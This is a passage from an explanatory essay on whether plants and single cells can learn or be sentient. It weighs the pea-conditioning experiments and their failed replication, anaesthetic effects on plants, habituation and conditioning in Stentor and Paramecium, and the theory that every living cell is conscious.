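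A second experiment with 83 seedlings counts against this explanation to some extent. The researchers ran the training at different phases of the plants' daily cycle, which they set by temperature. In the plants' daytime, most seedlings again grew towards the fan. When the training ran from their day into their night, 47 per cent did. When it took place at night, only 20 per cent did, and most grew towards where the light had last been, even though the fan was blowing. The fan evidently doesn't always override the seedlings' tendency to grow towards light. Gagliano and colleagues concluded that peas learn only when there would normally be light to find, but the groups were so small that the experiment needed repeating.

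Kasey Markel, a plant biologist, repeated the daytime experiment with more plants in *Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants* (2020). In the original, the two experimenters scored the plants themselves. Markel instead took the fans and lights off the mazes, shuffled the mazes and left the room. An observer with no other part in the experiment then recorded which arm each plant had entered.

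| | Gagliano and colleagues, first experiment | Markel |
|---|---|---|
| Plants tested with the fan | 26 | 103 |
| Undisturbed plants | 19 | 100 |
| Where undisturbed plants grew | All towards the last light | Only slightly more often towards the last light |
| Fan against no fan, trained together | p = 0.0027 | p = 0.335 |
| Fan against no fan, trained apart | p = 0.0017 | p = 0.387 |

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the fan had no effect. Markel's plants therefore showed no sign of learning. They also showed hardly any sign of growing in the dark towards the last place they had light, which the method assumes peas will do.

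Markel had added controls for what he called "fan-induced amnesia". These plants were trained with only the moving light and were first exposed to the fan on the test day. The fan made no significant difference. But plants without a fan also grew almost at random, so there was no preference for the fan to erase, and the control cannot rule out this explanation for the original experiment.

Markel excluded about 40 per cent of his plants because they reached the fork too early or too late. He also used a different variety of pea because the original was not available, and he had to choose his own lights because Gagliano did not answer his requests for the model.

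### The argument over the failed repeat

Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues (2020), in *Comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants'*, replied that Markel had not tested learning. Pavlov's experiment works because food always makes a dog salivate. If light does not reliably make a pea bend, there is nothing for the pea to associate with the fan. They suspected stray light, because their own mazes had stood about 20 centimetres apart in a dark room, whereas Markel's were crowded into a growth cabinet where light could leak from one maze to the next or reflect off the walls.

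In *Response to comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants'* (2020), Markel conceded that his plants had been closer together and had more background light than those in the original experiment. But all the lights came on together, so a plant received stray light only when it was receiving much more light from its own maze. He thought the original result was the surprising one, because experiments on growth towards light usually shine it from one side for three hours or more, and thale cress seedlings have barely begun to bend after one hour. The peas had an hour of light at a time, from a steep angle, after earlier sessions from the other side. The tip of a growing pea also sweeps around in circles, so even a plant that has bent the right way may be pointing elsewhere by the time it reaches the fork.

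Gagliano and colleagues are right that Markel's result is weak evidence about whether peas *can* learn. But his reply somewhat weakens their own study, because their conclusion depends on undisturbed peas following the last light every time, and nobody else has shown that they do. Markel's repeat is stronger evidence against the experiment as a test for learning than against learning in peas.

Calvo's laboratory has not confirmed the result either. In MINT Lab's *A case study of learning in plants*, the psychologist Charles Abramson and three researchers at Murcia list 11 problems they had in trying to repeat the experiment, from seed germination to the design of the apparatus. According to a University of Murcia project page, this set-up can neither establish learning nor rule it out, because the pipes are opaque and nobody can see how a plant came to be in one arm. The laboratory planned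 a new version, with seeds and methods from Gagliano, time-lapse photography, more plants and an analysis fixed in advance.

No one has successfully repeated the pea experiment. FORRT's *Learning by Association in Plants*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records one attempt, Markel's, and lists it as failed. In January 2026, Natalie Lawrence wrote in *What Counts As A Mind?* that nobody had been able to replicate the results. Lawrence is the Murcia laboratory's science communicator and wrote a book on plant intelligence with Calvo, so she has no motive to play down a success.

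Other teams have claimed associative learning by different methods. *Short-term transcriptional memory and association-forming ability of tomato plants* describes tomato plants exposed to ultrasound and drought stress together in a single training period. Afterwards, one stimulus alone produced the pattern of gene activity that normally goes with the other. Sensitisation could explain this result, because stress changes how plants respond for some time afterwards. In another experiment that Discover describes, seedlings that had been through a drought kept the pores on their leaves partly closed even after they had water again. A tomato plant that has been short of water may likewise respond differently to any disturbance, whether or not the drought was paired with ultrasound.

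Vishton and Bartosh (2025), in *Can Mimosa pudica Plants Enumerate Light Exposure Events?*, kept *Mimosa* plants on a repeating cycle of two days with light and one without. Over about 15 days, the plants came to move more in the dark hours before the lights were due to come on, and less before the day without light. When the researchers abruptly shortened the days from 24 to 20 hours, the pattern continued immediately, so the plants were not just following a 72-hour clock. When the researchers varied the length of the days at random between 10 and 32 hours, the pattern held only for days of 12 to 24 hours.

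Vishton and Bartosh suggest that the plants register the number of times the lights have come on. As with the flytrap, the explanation may be less abstract. A plant has received more light after two bright days than after one, and its movements could depend on how much energy it has stored. Stored energy alone wouldn't explain why the pattern took two weeks to appear, though a plant's daily rhythm might need that long to settle. The researchers ask for a replication with additional controls.

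### What anaesthetics do to a plant

In the 1870s the physiologist Claude Bernard exposed *Mimosa* to ether vapour and found that its leaves no longer folded when touched. Charles Darwin saw ether and chloroform do the same to sundews and Venus flytraps. The plants recovered within minutes of returning to fresh air.

Yokawa and colleagues updated these experiments in 2018. They filmed *Mimosa* leaves, pea tendrils, flytraps and sundews, and all stopped moving under anaesthetics. In the flytrap, ether abolished the action potentials. Lawrence describes a version that Calvo performs for live audiences. Calvo strokes a *Mimosa*, which folds while a monitor shows the electrical spike, then puts it under a bell jar with a pad soaked in anaesthetic. An hour later, a volunteer strokes the plant again, but the leaves don't move and the monitor shows no spike.

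Anaesthetics make people unconscious, and *Anaesthetics and plants* hypothesises that they do the same to plants. It argues that anaesthetics immobilise plants, animals and people in the same way, by blocking action potentials.

A Venus flytrap stops moving under ether because the electrical signal that shuts the trap does not reach it. Scherzer, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Ether anesthetics prevents touch-induced trigger hair calcium-electrical signals excite the Venus flytrap*, found that a hair touched under ether still produces its own calcium signal, but that the signal does not spread to the trap. The trap would therefore stay open whether or not the plant feels anything.

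Anaesthetics are also far from specific, since they dissolve in the fatty membranes around cells and attach to many proteins. *Diethyl ether anesthesia inhibits phototropic response in Arabidopsis thaliana* lists effects on germination, wound responses and responses to light, and traces the loss of growth towards light to disrupted movement of the growth hormone auxin. Lawrence notes that anaesthetics stop bacteria from dividing. If losing a function under anaesthetic were a sign of losing awareness, dividing bacteria and germinating seeds would also have to count as aware.

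Lidocaine is a local anaesthetic, which dentists use to numb a gum while the patient stays awake. *Effect of the General Anaesthetic Ketamine on Electrical and Ca2+ Signal Propagation* reports that lidocaine stops *Mimosa* from folding when absorbed through the roots, but has no effect on the flytrap. In people, lidocaine works by blocking a kind of sodium channel that plants don't have, so it must act on something else in *Mimosa*. A drug that leaves people conscious can therefore stop a plant from moving, which is the effect that is supposed to show the plant is unconscious.

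Immobility is a poor sign of unconsciousness even in mammals. Experiments on rats and goats in the 1990s showed that general anaesthetics suppress movement in response to injury largely by acting on the spinal cord, but remove awareness by acting on the brain. A surgical patient given a muscle relaxant but too little anaesthetic may be fully awake but unable to move. Anaesthetics immobilise plants and people in a similar way, but this is no evidence that they remove awareness in both.

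*Plant cognition after Darwin* compares the plant experiments with those on pain in fish. This gives the plant experiments too much credit, because morphine brought injured trout closer to normal behaviour, while ether only stops the flytrap from moving.

Nematodes also stop moving under volatile anaesthetics, but researchers can watch their individual neurons lose coordinated activity under isoflurane. This gives at least some basis for comparison with an anaesthetised brain.

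### The dispute over plant sentience

Segundo-Ortin and Calvo (2021), in *Consciousness and cognition in plants*, argue that if consciousness is a biological adaptation, we should not rule out in advance that plants have evolved their own form of it. They do not claim to have shown that plants are conscious. In a later article in *Animal Sentience*, they suggest that people leave plants out of the debate because they think plant behaviour is hard-wired and underestimate plant electrical signalling.

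Calvo puts the case more strongly in a statement on NOW Assembly's *Paco Calvo*, where he says that plants have all the functional structures that consciousness supposedly needs. Before time-lapse photography sped up their movements, he says, plants were like a locked-in patient who cannot even blink to show that she is awake.

The comparison of plants with locked-in patients assumes what it is meant to support. We believe a locked-in patient is conscious because she has a human brain and because other patients have learned to signal with their eyes and described what it was like. We have neither kind of evidence for a climbing bean, although time-lapse film shows it sweeping through the air and lunging at a pole.

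Whether plants have the right functional structures for sentience depends on how one describes the function. When a plant is bitten, a calcium wave carries a signal to every part of it. This counts as broadcasting on a loose reading of global workspace theory but not on a stricter one, and, as Birch complained, the theory does not specify how strict the reading should be.

Mallatt, Taiz and three colleagues replied to the advocates in *Debunking a myth* (2021), which takes their claims one at a time. On learning, it separates classical conditioning from operant learning, which is learning from the results of one's own actions. The peas showed at most classical conditioning, which people may be capable of without awareness. *Cell consciousness* adds that plants show no operant learning. (Mallatt also holds that consciousness needs a complex brain, which would exclude plants whatever they learned.)

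The sceptics also dispute the significance of the electrical signals. Science Focus' *Plants* describes how plants use them to regulate the movement of ions across membranes and to carry messages over long distances. A fire alarm also carries messages without being sentient, so advocates need evidence that plants do more with their signals than transmit them.

Proponents of plant sentience have some relevant behaviour to cite. The flytrap combines successive touches, and a climbing bean adjusts its growth to what several senses detect. These abilities may not amount to much, but *Cell consciousness* does not settle the question by calling plant behaviour "genetically programmed", since genes also build the brain of a bee.

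### Whether cognition would be evidence

Even a successful replication of the pea experiment might not be evidence that plants are sentient. In *Cognition is not evidence of sentience*, a reply to Segundo-Ortin and Calvo, Bennett (2023) accepts that plants process and integrate complex information and that this could perhaps be called cognition. He denies that any amount of it would be evidence of sentience, or that we need sentience to understand what plants do. Markel thought a positive result in his own experiment would have been exciting for the study of learning but would not have shown that peas are conscious.

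A gel that Lawrence describes illustrates Bennett's case. Researchers in Finland developed the gel, which contains gold nanoparticles. At first it melts when heated but not when a light shines on it. After heat and light together, light alone will melt it. Nobody supposes that the gel feels the heat. If a gel can pass a simple conditioning test, an organism without feelings might pass it just as easily, so passing tells us very little about whether an organism is sentient.

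As a general rule, though, Bennett's claim is too strong. The case for sentience in bees and crabs also rests largely on what they learn, remember and weigh up, so if no cognitive ability is ever evidence of sentience, most of that case is lost too. He could reply that such abilities count only in animals with brains like ours, but that assumes brains are relevant to sentience, which Calvo disputes.

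Most kinds of cognition are arguably not evidence of sentience, and in 2024 the philosopher Mads Jørgensen Hansen applied this point to the debate over plants. Hansen argued that the similarities to animals that advocates cite, in behaviour and signalling, do not in themselves indicate consciousness, and that no existing test on plants bears on the question. Hansen recommends testing plants for Birch's cluster of abilities, which includes learning across a gap in time (trace conditioning). Until someone does so, there is no evidence of plant sentience to debate.

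In *Do Plants Have Cognition?*, a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, Florka (2025) finds no evidence or theoretical reason to attribute sentience to plants, but accepts that the science of consciousness is too young to rule it out.

Other proposed tests have a calibration problem. *A litmus test for plant consciousness* proposes a numerical index and would treat any plant scoring above a threshold as probably sentient. Botanists would then have to justify and limit harmful experiments on it, as researchers already must with vertebrates. But setting such a threshold requires measuring organisms whose sentience is already known, and there are no such plants.

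### The trace-conditioning project in Murcia

MINT Lab in Murcia says its project "Behavioral Evidence for Plant Consciousness" aims to find out whether plants are capable of trace conditioning, one of the tests in Birch's cluster. The project runs from 2024 to 2026 with a grant of $243,679 from the V. Kann Rasmussen Foundation.

The team had not announced a result by mid-2026. In January Lawrence wrote that they planned first to revisit simple conditioning with more rigorous methods and then to try trace conditioning. They were still working out what counts as a meaningful stimulus for a pea and how to tell whether it has learned. In *New studies suggest consciousness exists in organisms without brains*, published in June, Lawrence still described the laboratory as building a framework for such tests. The laboratory also has other work in progress. Feehly's *How AI is revealing the hidden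 intelligence of plants and fungi* describes one such study, of electrical signals in beans with a form of jet lag, but it does not test for sentience.

According to the project's description, extending sentience to plants could reshape our ethical relationship with nature. Researchers who hope for a particular answer can still run a fair test, but they have more reason to fix the analysis in advance and have outsiders score the plants, as Markel did.

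A positive result would be remarkable but hard to interpret. The test is considered significant because people seem to need awareness to learn across a gap between two stimuli. *Pain anticipation is a new behavioural sign of minimally conscious state* reports that patients with damage to the hippocampus on both sides of the brain typically fail to learn across a gap, but can still learn when the stimuli overlap. The same article also mentions reports of trace conditioning under anaesthesia and during sleep. If these hold up, even people can sometimes learn across a gap without being conscious.

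It isn't clear what would count as a gap between two stimuli in a plant. The changes a breeze causes in the plant may last for minutes or hours after the fan stops. The flytrap links touches 20 seconds apart using only calcium that has not yet drained away. A pea could link a breeze and a light half an hour apart in the same way, through a hormone that was still present when the light came on, so the effects of the two events would overlap inside the plant. To rule this out, the researchers would have to find out what the breeze does inside the pea and wait for those effects to wear off before turning on the light.

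Birch's method would also require the researchers to repeat the test while keeping the pea from consciously perceiving the stimulus, and nobody knows how to do that to a plant.

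## Single cells: the evidence for learning in Paramecium, Stentor and slime moulds

Some single cells react to a tap at once and are ready for another within a minute, whereas a pea takes days to reach the fork of a maze. Researchers can therefore test hundreds of cells, with the same controls they use on animals.

Most of this work concerns ciliates, single cells that carry rows of tiny beating hairs. *Paramecium* swims freely in ponds. *Stentor* is shaped like a trumpet and grows to about a millimetre, large enough to see with the naked eye. It anchors its narrow end to a surface and sweeps food into its wide end. When something disturbs it, it quickly contracts into a ball and can't feed for about 45 seconds, until it stretches out again, so it would go hungry if it contracted at every harmless bump.

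### Jennings and the order of escape

In 1906 the zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings described what *Stentor roeselii* does when something keeps irritating it. At first it doesn't react, then it bends away, changes the beat of its hairs, contracts, and finally detaches and swims off. Jennings argued that something inside the cell must have changed, since the same stimulus now produced a different response. Gershman, Balbi and colleagues (2021), in *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells*, note that he was careful to rule out fatigue.

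Most experts later dismissed his account because another team could not reproduce it, but that team had used a different species of *Stentor*. In 2019 Dexter, Prabakaran and Gunawardena tested the original species and confirmed the sequence. In Williams's *Single-Celled Organism Appears to Make Decisions*, the cell biologist Wallace Marshall says a single cell can evidently choose among several responses in a defined order.

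"Choose" may be too strong a word. Suppose each irritation raises the level of some chemical, and the cell bends away at a low level, contracts at a higher one and detaches at an even higher one. It would then go through the stages in order, and the level of that chemical would be the only record of its past it needed.

### Conditioning Paramecium

Early researchers tested whether *Paramecium* learns from the results of its actions. In a 1911 experiment the cells had to turn round in a narrow glass tube, and they got quicker with practice. In 1940 another researcher used a wider tube, and the cells became faster at escaping by swimming down, which they seemed to have learned brought relief. But in 1994 Hinkle and Wood gave *Stentor* a tube with the exit at the top, and the cells still swam down more and more often. Being in the tube apparently made them swim down, whether or not that led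 to the exit.

As a psychology graduate student at Indiana University, Beatrice Gelber trained *Paramecium* using the bacteria it eats. She dipped a wire into the culture for 15 seconds at a time, coating it with bacteria on every third dip. Then she dipped a clean wire and counted the cells that clung to it. She reported in 1952 that more cells clung to the clean wire than before training, and more than in a group with no training. The number did not change in another group exposed only to clean wires, so the trained cells had not simply become used to the wire.

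Neither control dealt with bacteria that the wire might have left behind in the water. The psychologist Donald Jensen raised this objection in 1957, after sampling the fluid following training and finding many bacteria near the wire's position and few further away. The cells might therefore have been gathering where the food was. Gelber replied that she had stirred the fluid between trials, and that Jensen had used bacteria at concentrations several orders of magnitude higher than hers. Jensen answered that her stirring was too gentle to disperse them. Soon afterwards Katz and Deterline repeated Gelber's result, but when they stirred the culture vigorously after the last training trial, the response to the wire disappeared.

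That experiment did much to discredit her work. Gershman and colleagues defend her with a finding from animal research, that conditioning weakens when a reward turns up as often without the signal as with it. They argue that the stirring broke the link between wire and food by spreading the bacteria everywhere. This reading is strained, because in the animal experiments behind the idea the unsignalled rewards or shocks continue throughout training, whereas these cells were stirred once, just before the test. A simpler explanation is that the food near the wire had gone. The vigorous stirring may also have disturbed the cells, an objection the flatworm researcher James McConnell illustrated by remarking that a well-trained rat might not run its maze either if someone shook it first.

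Some of Gelber's other results are harder to explain by leftover bacteria. Her trained cells did not approach the wire in the dark, where a patch of food should have been just as attractive. They still responded three hours after training if she had spaced the trials widely, but not if she had crowded them together. Animals show the same pattern, and it isn't obvious why leftover bacteria would produce it. The direct test would be to move trained cells into fresh fluid before offering them a clean wire.

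Hennessey, Rucker and McDiarmid (1979) ran the best-controlled of the older experiments. They paired a vibration with an electric shock, and their *Paramecium* learned to make an avoidance response to the vibration. A comparison group that received vibrations and shocks at unrelated times did not learn, which makes sensitisation an unlikely explanation. The comparison also answers an objection to earlier shock experiments, that the current might have changed the chemistry of the water, because any such change would have occurred in both groups. The trained cells still responded to the vibration up to 24 hours later.

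Gershman and colleagues conclude that Gelber convincingly demonstrated conditioning. Hennessey's experiment is better evidence than Gelber's that *Paramecium* can learn by association, but other experiments with shock or heat gave inconsistent results. Gershman told The Scientist that the idea "still doesn't go down well" with some *Paramecium* biologists.

### How chemistry can produce habituation

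Habituation is much less controversial in single cells, and a process as simple as a leaky integrator could produce it. A leaky integrator is a quantity that rises with each stimulus and drains away over time. Calcium in a flytrap behaves this way, although its build-up triggers a response, while in habituation the build-up would suppress one.

Let *x* be the number of chemical tags on a cell's touch receptors, in arbitrary units, and suppose that tags make the receptors less sensitive. Each tap adds 10 units, and half of whatever is there disappears every minute. If taps come once a minute, the level just before the next tap is

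next *x* = (*x* + 10) ÷ 2

The cell contracts only if the tap's strength is greater than *x*. The table lists the value of *x* just before each tap, and every tap has a strength of 8.

| Tap | First series | Again, after a 3-minute rest | Again, after a 10-minute rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0: contracts | 2.5: contracts | 0: contracts |
| 2 | 5: contracts | 6.2: contracts | 5: contracts |
| 3 | 7.5: contracts | 8.1: ignores it | 7.5: contracts |
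| 4 | 8.8: ignores it | 9.1: ignores it | 8.8: ignores it |

(The first series has six taps, of which the table shows four.)

The invented cell has several features of real habituation. It stops responding after a few taps and responds again after a rest. If the taps come every two minutes, *x* never rises above 3.4 and the cell keeps contracting. It also contracts when tapped at strength 20 after it has stopped responding to taps of strength 8.

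Real *Stentor* cells that ignore a tap also still contract at full speed when hit harder, so the fibres that contract the cell can't be worn out. In 1969 David Wood found further evidence against fatigue when he saw that how much a cell habituated depended on the number and pattern of taps, not on how many times it had contracted.

*Optogenetically induced cellular habituation in non-neuronal cells* uses recovery after rest to distinguish habituation from fatigue. Wood's comparison is more informative, because a tired muscle also recovers after rest.

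### Why faster relearning needs a slower variable

Wood also found that *Stentor* habituates faster the second time. After a rest, the cells contract again as they did at first but stop sooner. Psychologists call this potentiation, and it occurs in animals too.

The table shows why it is hard to demonstrate. After a three-minute rest, the invented cell contracts at the first tap, so an observer might think it had fully recovered. But some of the old *x* remains, and the cell ignores the third tap instead of the fourth. After ten minutes, hardly any *x* is left and the cell relearns at its original speed. Because the cell has only one variable, it must behave the same way whenever *x* is at a given level, whatever happened to it before.

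To relearn faster after a full recovery, the cell needs a second variable, *y*, that outlasts *x*. Suppose *y* builds up during the first series, takes hours to fade, and raises the amount each tap adds to *x* from 10 units to 14. After the ten-minute rest, *x* is back to zero, but it is at 7 by the second tap and 10.5 by the third, so the cell ignores the third tap. The memory of the first series was stored in *y*, and the cell's response to a single tap would not reveal it.

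*A quantitative portrait of habituation in Stentor coeruleus*, a 2026 preprint by researchers at Harvard, looked for such a variable in real cells. A device under the dish delivered two series of 60 taps. The taps came one, two or three minutes apart, and the rest between the series lasted one, two, three or five hours. That made 12 conditions, with 100 cells in each. The table gives the results for cells that rested for one hour.

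| Time between taps | Taps needed to halve the response, first series | Starting response in second series, as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 11.0 | 70% |
| 2 minutes | 11.8 | 47% |
| 3 minutes | 13.1 | 33% |

The cells that received taps less often took longer to recover. A single leaky integrator would produce the opposite result, because frequent taps leave more *x* to drain away. The researchers infer that several quantities change on different timescales. However, 60 taps take three times as long at three-minute intervals as at one-minute intervals, so any slow process also had more time to build up.

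When the researchers tapped the cells once a minute, rested them for an hour and repeated the taps, the response halved in 36 per cent fewer taps the second time. But the cells had recovered to only 70 per cent of their starting response, so leftover *x* could be the reason. The researchers therefore compared how fast the response was falling when it was at the same level in both series. If *x* were the only variable, the speeds should have matched, but they differed in all 12 conditions.

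The journal *eLife* published the preprint with its reviews. One reviewer had long suspected that potentiation in *Stentor* was only incomplete recovery, and considered the new analysis strong evidence against that. That reviewer also asked why the results looked odd in one condition, with taps two minutes apart and an hour's rest. The researchers traced this to the shape of the curve they had fitted to the second series. The other reviewer thought readers would need more help to follow the argument about potentiation. In reply, the researchers promised to be less definite about how potentiation fades.

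The odd condition points to a weakness in the method. A cell either contracts or doesn't, so nobody can observe how fast its response is falling. The researchers had to fit a smooth curve to 60 yes-or-no results per series and measure its slope, which depends partly on the type of curve they chose. Potentiation also shrank as the rests grew longer and the cells recovered more. A strong effect in fully recovered cells would be more convincing.

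Several groups have built models of this kind. Ellipse's *Single cells are capable of learning* describes one of *Stentor* in which fast reactions let the cell respond at once while slower ones store a trace. Marshall's *Learning sans neurons in a unicellular organism* presents another model with separate timescales, which his laboratory is testing with mixed sequences of strong and weak taps.

### Blocking protein synthesis

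Marshall's laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) has also looked for the molecules behind habituation in *Stentor*. Animals generally need to make new proteins to form lasting memories, so Deepa Rajan, Marshall and colleagues gave *Stentor* two drugs that block protein synthesis, cycloheximide and puromycin, and jolted the cells once a minute. *Molecular pathways for learning in the single-cell Stentor coeruleus* (2026) reports that the treated cells habituated faster.

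UCSF's account of the work proposes that the cell stores the memory by modifying proteins it already has. Each jolt lets in calcium, which activates an enzyme called CaMKII. The enzyme attaches chemical tags to certain proteins, perhaps including the receptors that detect touch. Animal neurons use the same enzyme to adjust the sensitivity of their receptors. Wojciechowska (2026) reports in *Pamięć bez mózgu i neuronów* that KN-93, a drug that inhibits CaMKII, slowed the learning.

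Gadye suggests in *How a Brainless Organism Learns Using Neuron-Like Machinery* that blocking protein synthesis could speed up habituation by letting the cell divert its energy to tagging. Another possible explanation is that the drug slows the leak in the leaky integrator, which it would do if the cell normally replaces tagged proteins with new ones. If three quarters of *x* survives each minute instead of half, the levels before the first three taps become 0, 7.5 and 13.1, and the cell ignores the third tap instead of the fourth. A slower leak should also keep treated cells habituated for longer, and according to Wojciechowska they did stay habituated longer.

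When a habituated *Stentor* divides, both daughter cells are habituated too. The daughters share the parent's contents, so each would receive tagged proteins.

### A weak tap before a strong one

Samuel Gershman's laboratory at Harvard, which also tried and failed to condition flatworms, reported associative learning in *Stentor coeruleus* in a separate 2026 preprint. The researchers first habituated cells to strong taps, delivering 60 at 45-second intervals, according to Naked Science's *Одноклеточный организм проявил способность к сложному обучению*. They then paired a weak tap, which normally makes few cells contract, with a strong one a second later. They repeated the pair every 45 seconds, according to Refractor's *Single-celled blob proves you don't need a brain to learn stuff*.

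The share of cells that contracted at the weak tap first rose and then fell. Gershman interprets the rise as learning that the weak tap predicts the strong one. The fall could be habituation, since predicting the strong tap is of little use once the cell no longer responds to it.

Rambler's *Одноклеточный организм без мозга оказался способен к условным рефлексам* quotes Gershman as saying that the rise does not occur when the weak tap comes alone. This control shows that the strong taps matter, but it cannot exclude sensitisation, because the control cells never receive a strong tap.

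An unpaired group could help distinguish sensitisation from association. Researchers might give it alternating weak and strong taps, 45 seconds apart. Each weak tap would still come about 45 seconds after a strong one, as in the paired group, but another strong tap would no longer follow within a second. If responses to the weak tap rose in this group too, sensitisation would be the better explanation. If they rose only in the paired group, the timing must matter, which would be good evidence for association. Hennessey and colleagues used a control of this kind on *Paramecium*, as did the researchers who trained sea anemones with light and shock.

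The rise and fall can occur without association. *Engineering Basal Cognition* models a gene circuit that becomes more responsive to a repeated stimulus and then less, with nothing to associate it with. Sensitisation is also more of a worry here than in the anemones, because both taps probably act on the same receptors. A strong tap could leave a receptor slightly easier to trigger, whereas the shock used on the anemones is less likely to do that to whatever detects light.

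### Amoebas, slime moulds and bacteria

Other researchers claim associative learning in amoebas. Carrasco-Pujante, Bringas and colleagues (2021) compared several species in *Associative Conditioning Is a Robust Systemic Behavior in Unicellular Organisms*, and Money (2026), in *Cellular Autonomy in Evolution*, describes amoebas that learned to find food by its location in an electric field. The main question is again whether amoebas that experienced the field and the food separately would move in the same way.

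The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* spends much of its life as a plasmodium, a single yellow cell with many nuclei that can spread over several centimetres. *Thoughts from the forest floor* describes how Boisseau and colleagues made plasmodia cross an agar bridge containing quinine, a bitter repellent, to reach food. The plasmodia showed a clear aversion to the bridge at first, but the aversion faded over five days of repeated crossings. The same happened with caffeine, but plasmodia that had got used to one substance still avoided the other. Fatigue does not explain this, because a tired slime mould would have been slow to react to both.

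The habituation also survives when a trained plasmodium fuses with a genetically identical one. *Perspectives on Principles of Cellular Behavior from the Biophysics of Protists* describes fusion as a way of transferring learned responses from one slime mould to another. It mentions that sodium may have a role in such cellular processes, though the mechanisms are mostly unclear. A slime mould may absorb some of the repellent during training and then react less to what it already contains. This would explain why habituation to quinine doesn't reduce the response to caffeine, and why the effect spreads when two cells mix their contents. It would still meet the behavioural definition of habituation, but calling it memory would be an overstatement.

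Bacteria keep an even simpler record of recent conditions. *Escherichia coli* swims in straight runs, broken by tumbles that point it in a random direction, much as a nematode alternates runs and pirouettes. To move towards food, it has to tumble less often when conditions are improving, so it needs some way to compare the present with a few seconds ago. When food molecules bind to its receptors, they suppress tumbling. Enzymes then gradually attach methyl groups to the receptors, which returns tumbling to its usual rate even though the food is still there. If the bacterium swims into richer water, binding increases before the enzymes can add enough methyl groups to offset it, and the run continues.

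The number of methyl groups therefore reflects roughly how much food there was a moment ago. In its simplest form this system is an integrator without a leak, because the number keeps changing until tumbling returns to normal, whatever the concentration. Biologists call this adaptation. Human eyes adapt similarly when someone walks into a dark cinema, and few people would say that the eyes had learned. Bacteria can also carry traces of past conditions for longer. Georgia Tech's *Bacteria Can Learn and Form Memories Without a Brain* reports that they store such memories across generations and adjust their behaviour accordingly.

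### Learning in cells and experience

Jennings wrote that if an amoeba were a large animal, we would immediately credit it with "states of pleasure and pain, of hunger, desire, and the like". Money quotes the remark and thinks later research has strengthened the impression. Jennings may well have been right about how people would react, but people also say that a robot vacuum cleaner is looking for its charger. Our readiness to attribute desires to something is therefore weak evidence that it has them.

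Habituation barely changes the odds that a cell is sentient, because the worked example suggests that a cell without feelings could easily habituate, using one quantity that rises and drains away. Even a cell that relearns faster needs only two such quantities. Gershman and colleagues note that the biochemist Daniel Koshland found habituation in PC12 cells, a mammalian cell line grown in laboratories. It would be odd to treat that finding as evidence that PC12 cells are sentient.

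The resemblance between *Stentor* and our neurons is weak evidence that *Stentor* feels anything, because CaMKII also works in heart muscle, and nobody thinks the heart has experiences of its own. But these findings do not rule out feeling in *Stentor*, just as tracing the nematode's circuit did not rule it out in the worm.

Associative learning would be somewhat better evidence, but the *Stentor* result suggests that it may require very little. The weak tap ends a second before the strong one arrives, so cells that connected the two would have learned across a gap in time, as in trace conditioning. But calcium from the weak tap might still be in the cell when the strong tap comes, just as calcium remains in a flytrap's cells between touches.

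Single cells in our own brains may also learn. Gershman and colleagues cite evidence that when an animal learns to blink between a signal and a puff of air, individual Purkinje cells (large neurons in the cerebellum) store the length of that interval. If so, a neuron can learn the timing of events by itself, yet hardly anyone takes that to mean that each Purkinje cell has subjective experience.

Anyone who is sure that cells have no feelings should therefore also give less weight to simple conditioning in nematodes and sea anemones. Nobody has shown that any single cell meets all the requirements of unlimited associative learning, but *Stentor* would be a convenient subject for some of the tests. For example, once cells responded to a weak tap that predicted a strong one, researchers could pair a flash of light with the weak tap alone and see whether the cells began to contract at the light.

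## The claim that every living cell is sentient

The psychologist Arthur Reber believes that every living cell has experiences of its own. He includes individual neurons such as Purkinje cells, which hardly anyone else considers sentient. He has developed this theory, called the cellular basis of consciousness (CBC), with William Miller and the botanist František Baluška. In *Could All Life Be Sentient?*, the philosopher Evan Thompson (2022) examines a different argument for the same conclusion, one that starts from the fact that a living thing has to keep itself alive.

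### The cellular basis of consciousness

Reber (2016), in *Caterpillars, consciousness and the origins of mind*, traces the theory to a caterpillar he watched eating his basil. It clipped each leaf a little differently, as if it were deciding where to bite, and he came to think it had a mind. He proposed as an axiom that an organism has the foundations of mind if it has flexible cell walls, is sensitive to its surroundings and can move about. This excluded plants and fungi, which have rigid walls and stay where they are.

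Reber, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *The CBC theory and its entailments*, hold that all living organisms, and only living organisms, are conscious, self-aware and able to feel things as good or bad. They argue that bacteria remember, navigate, make decisions and cooperate, and that some put themselves at risk for other cells in their colony. They find it inconceivable that unfeeling mechanisms could produce all this, because evolution would have had to assemble a separate mechanism for each ability. They add that life on Earth arose once and that evolution rarely discards what works, so every later organism would have inherited sentience from the first cells.

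Baluška, Miller and Reber (2021), in *Biomolecular Basis of Cellular Consciousness via Subcellular Nanobrains*, propose which parts of a cell make it sentient. They give the name "nanobrain" to the outer membrane, which is electrically excitable and crowded with receptors, ion channels and pumps, and suggest that it generates a field through which sensory information affects the rest of the cell. In their view, cells with a nucleus have a second nanobrain, consisting of the surface of the nucleus and a nearby structure that organises microtubules, which are protein tubes in the cell's internal skeleton. They think this second nanobrain descends from a small cell that merged with a larger one, and that microtubules and filaments of the protein actin add to the field by vibrating. On this account, a neuron has a well-developed nanobrain and a mature red blood cell has a shrunken one.

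The 2023 paper gives three requirements for consciousness: an enclosing membrane, an apparatus that takes in and assesses information across the whole cell, and a memory that the cell can use. These would help explain how a cell detects sugar and swims towards it, but not why detecting sugar should feel like anything. Thompson objects that the theory assumes that a cell's sensing is feeling, and then proposes which parts do the sensing.

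### Whether the behaviour of cells is evidence

David Robinson, Mallatt, Taiz and two other biologists replied in *Cell consciousness* (2024) that no empirical evidence supports the theory. They discuss how bacteria swim towards food, which Reber and colleagues offer as a case of memory and decision-making. A few molecular reactions produce this behaviour, and a fairly simple set of equations describes them. Individual bacteria behave differently because the amount of each protein they contain varies by chance.

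They also find no convincing evidence that bacteria learn by association. Some bacteria prepare for one change when they detect another, but natural selection can produce this response without any individual bacterium learning that the two are linked. For example, if oxygen usually falls soon after the temperature rises, mutants that respond to warmth by preparing for low oxygen will leave more descendants.

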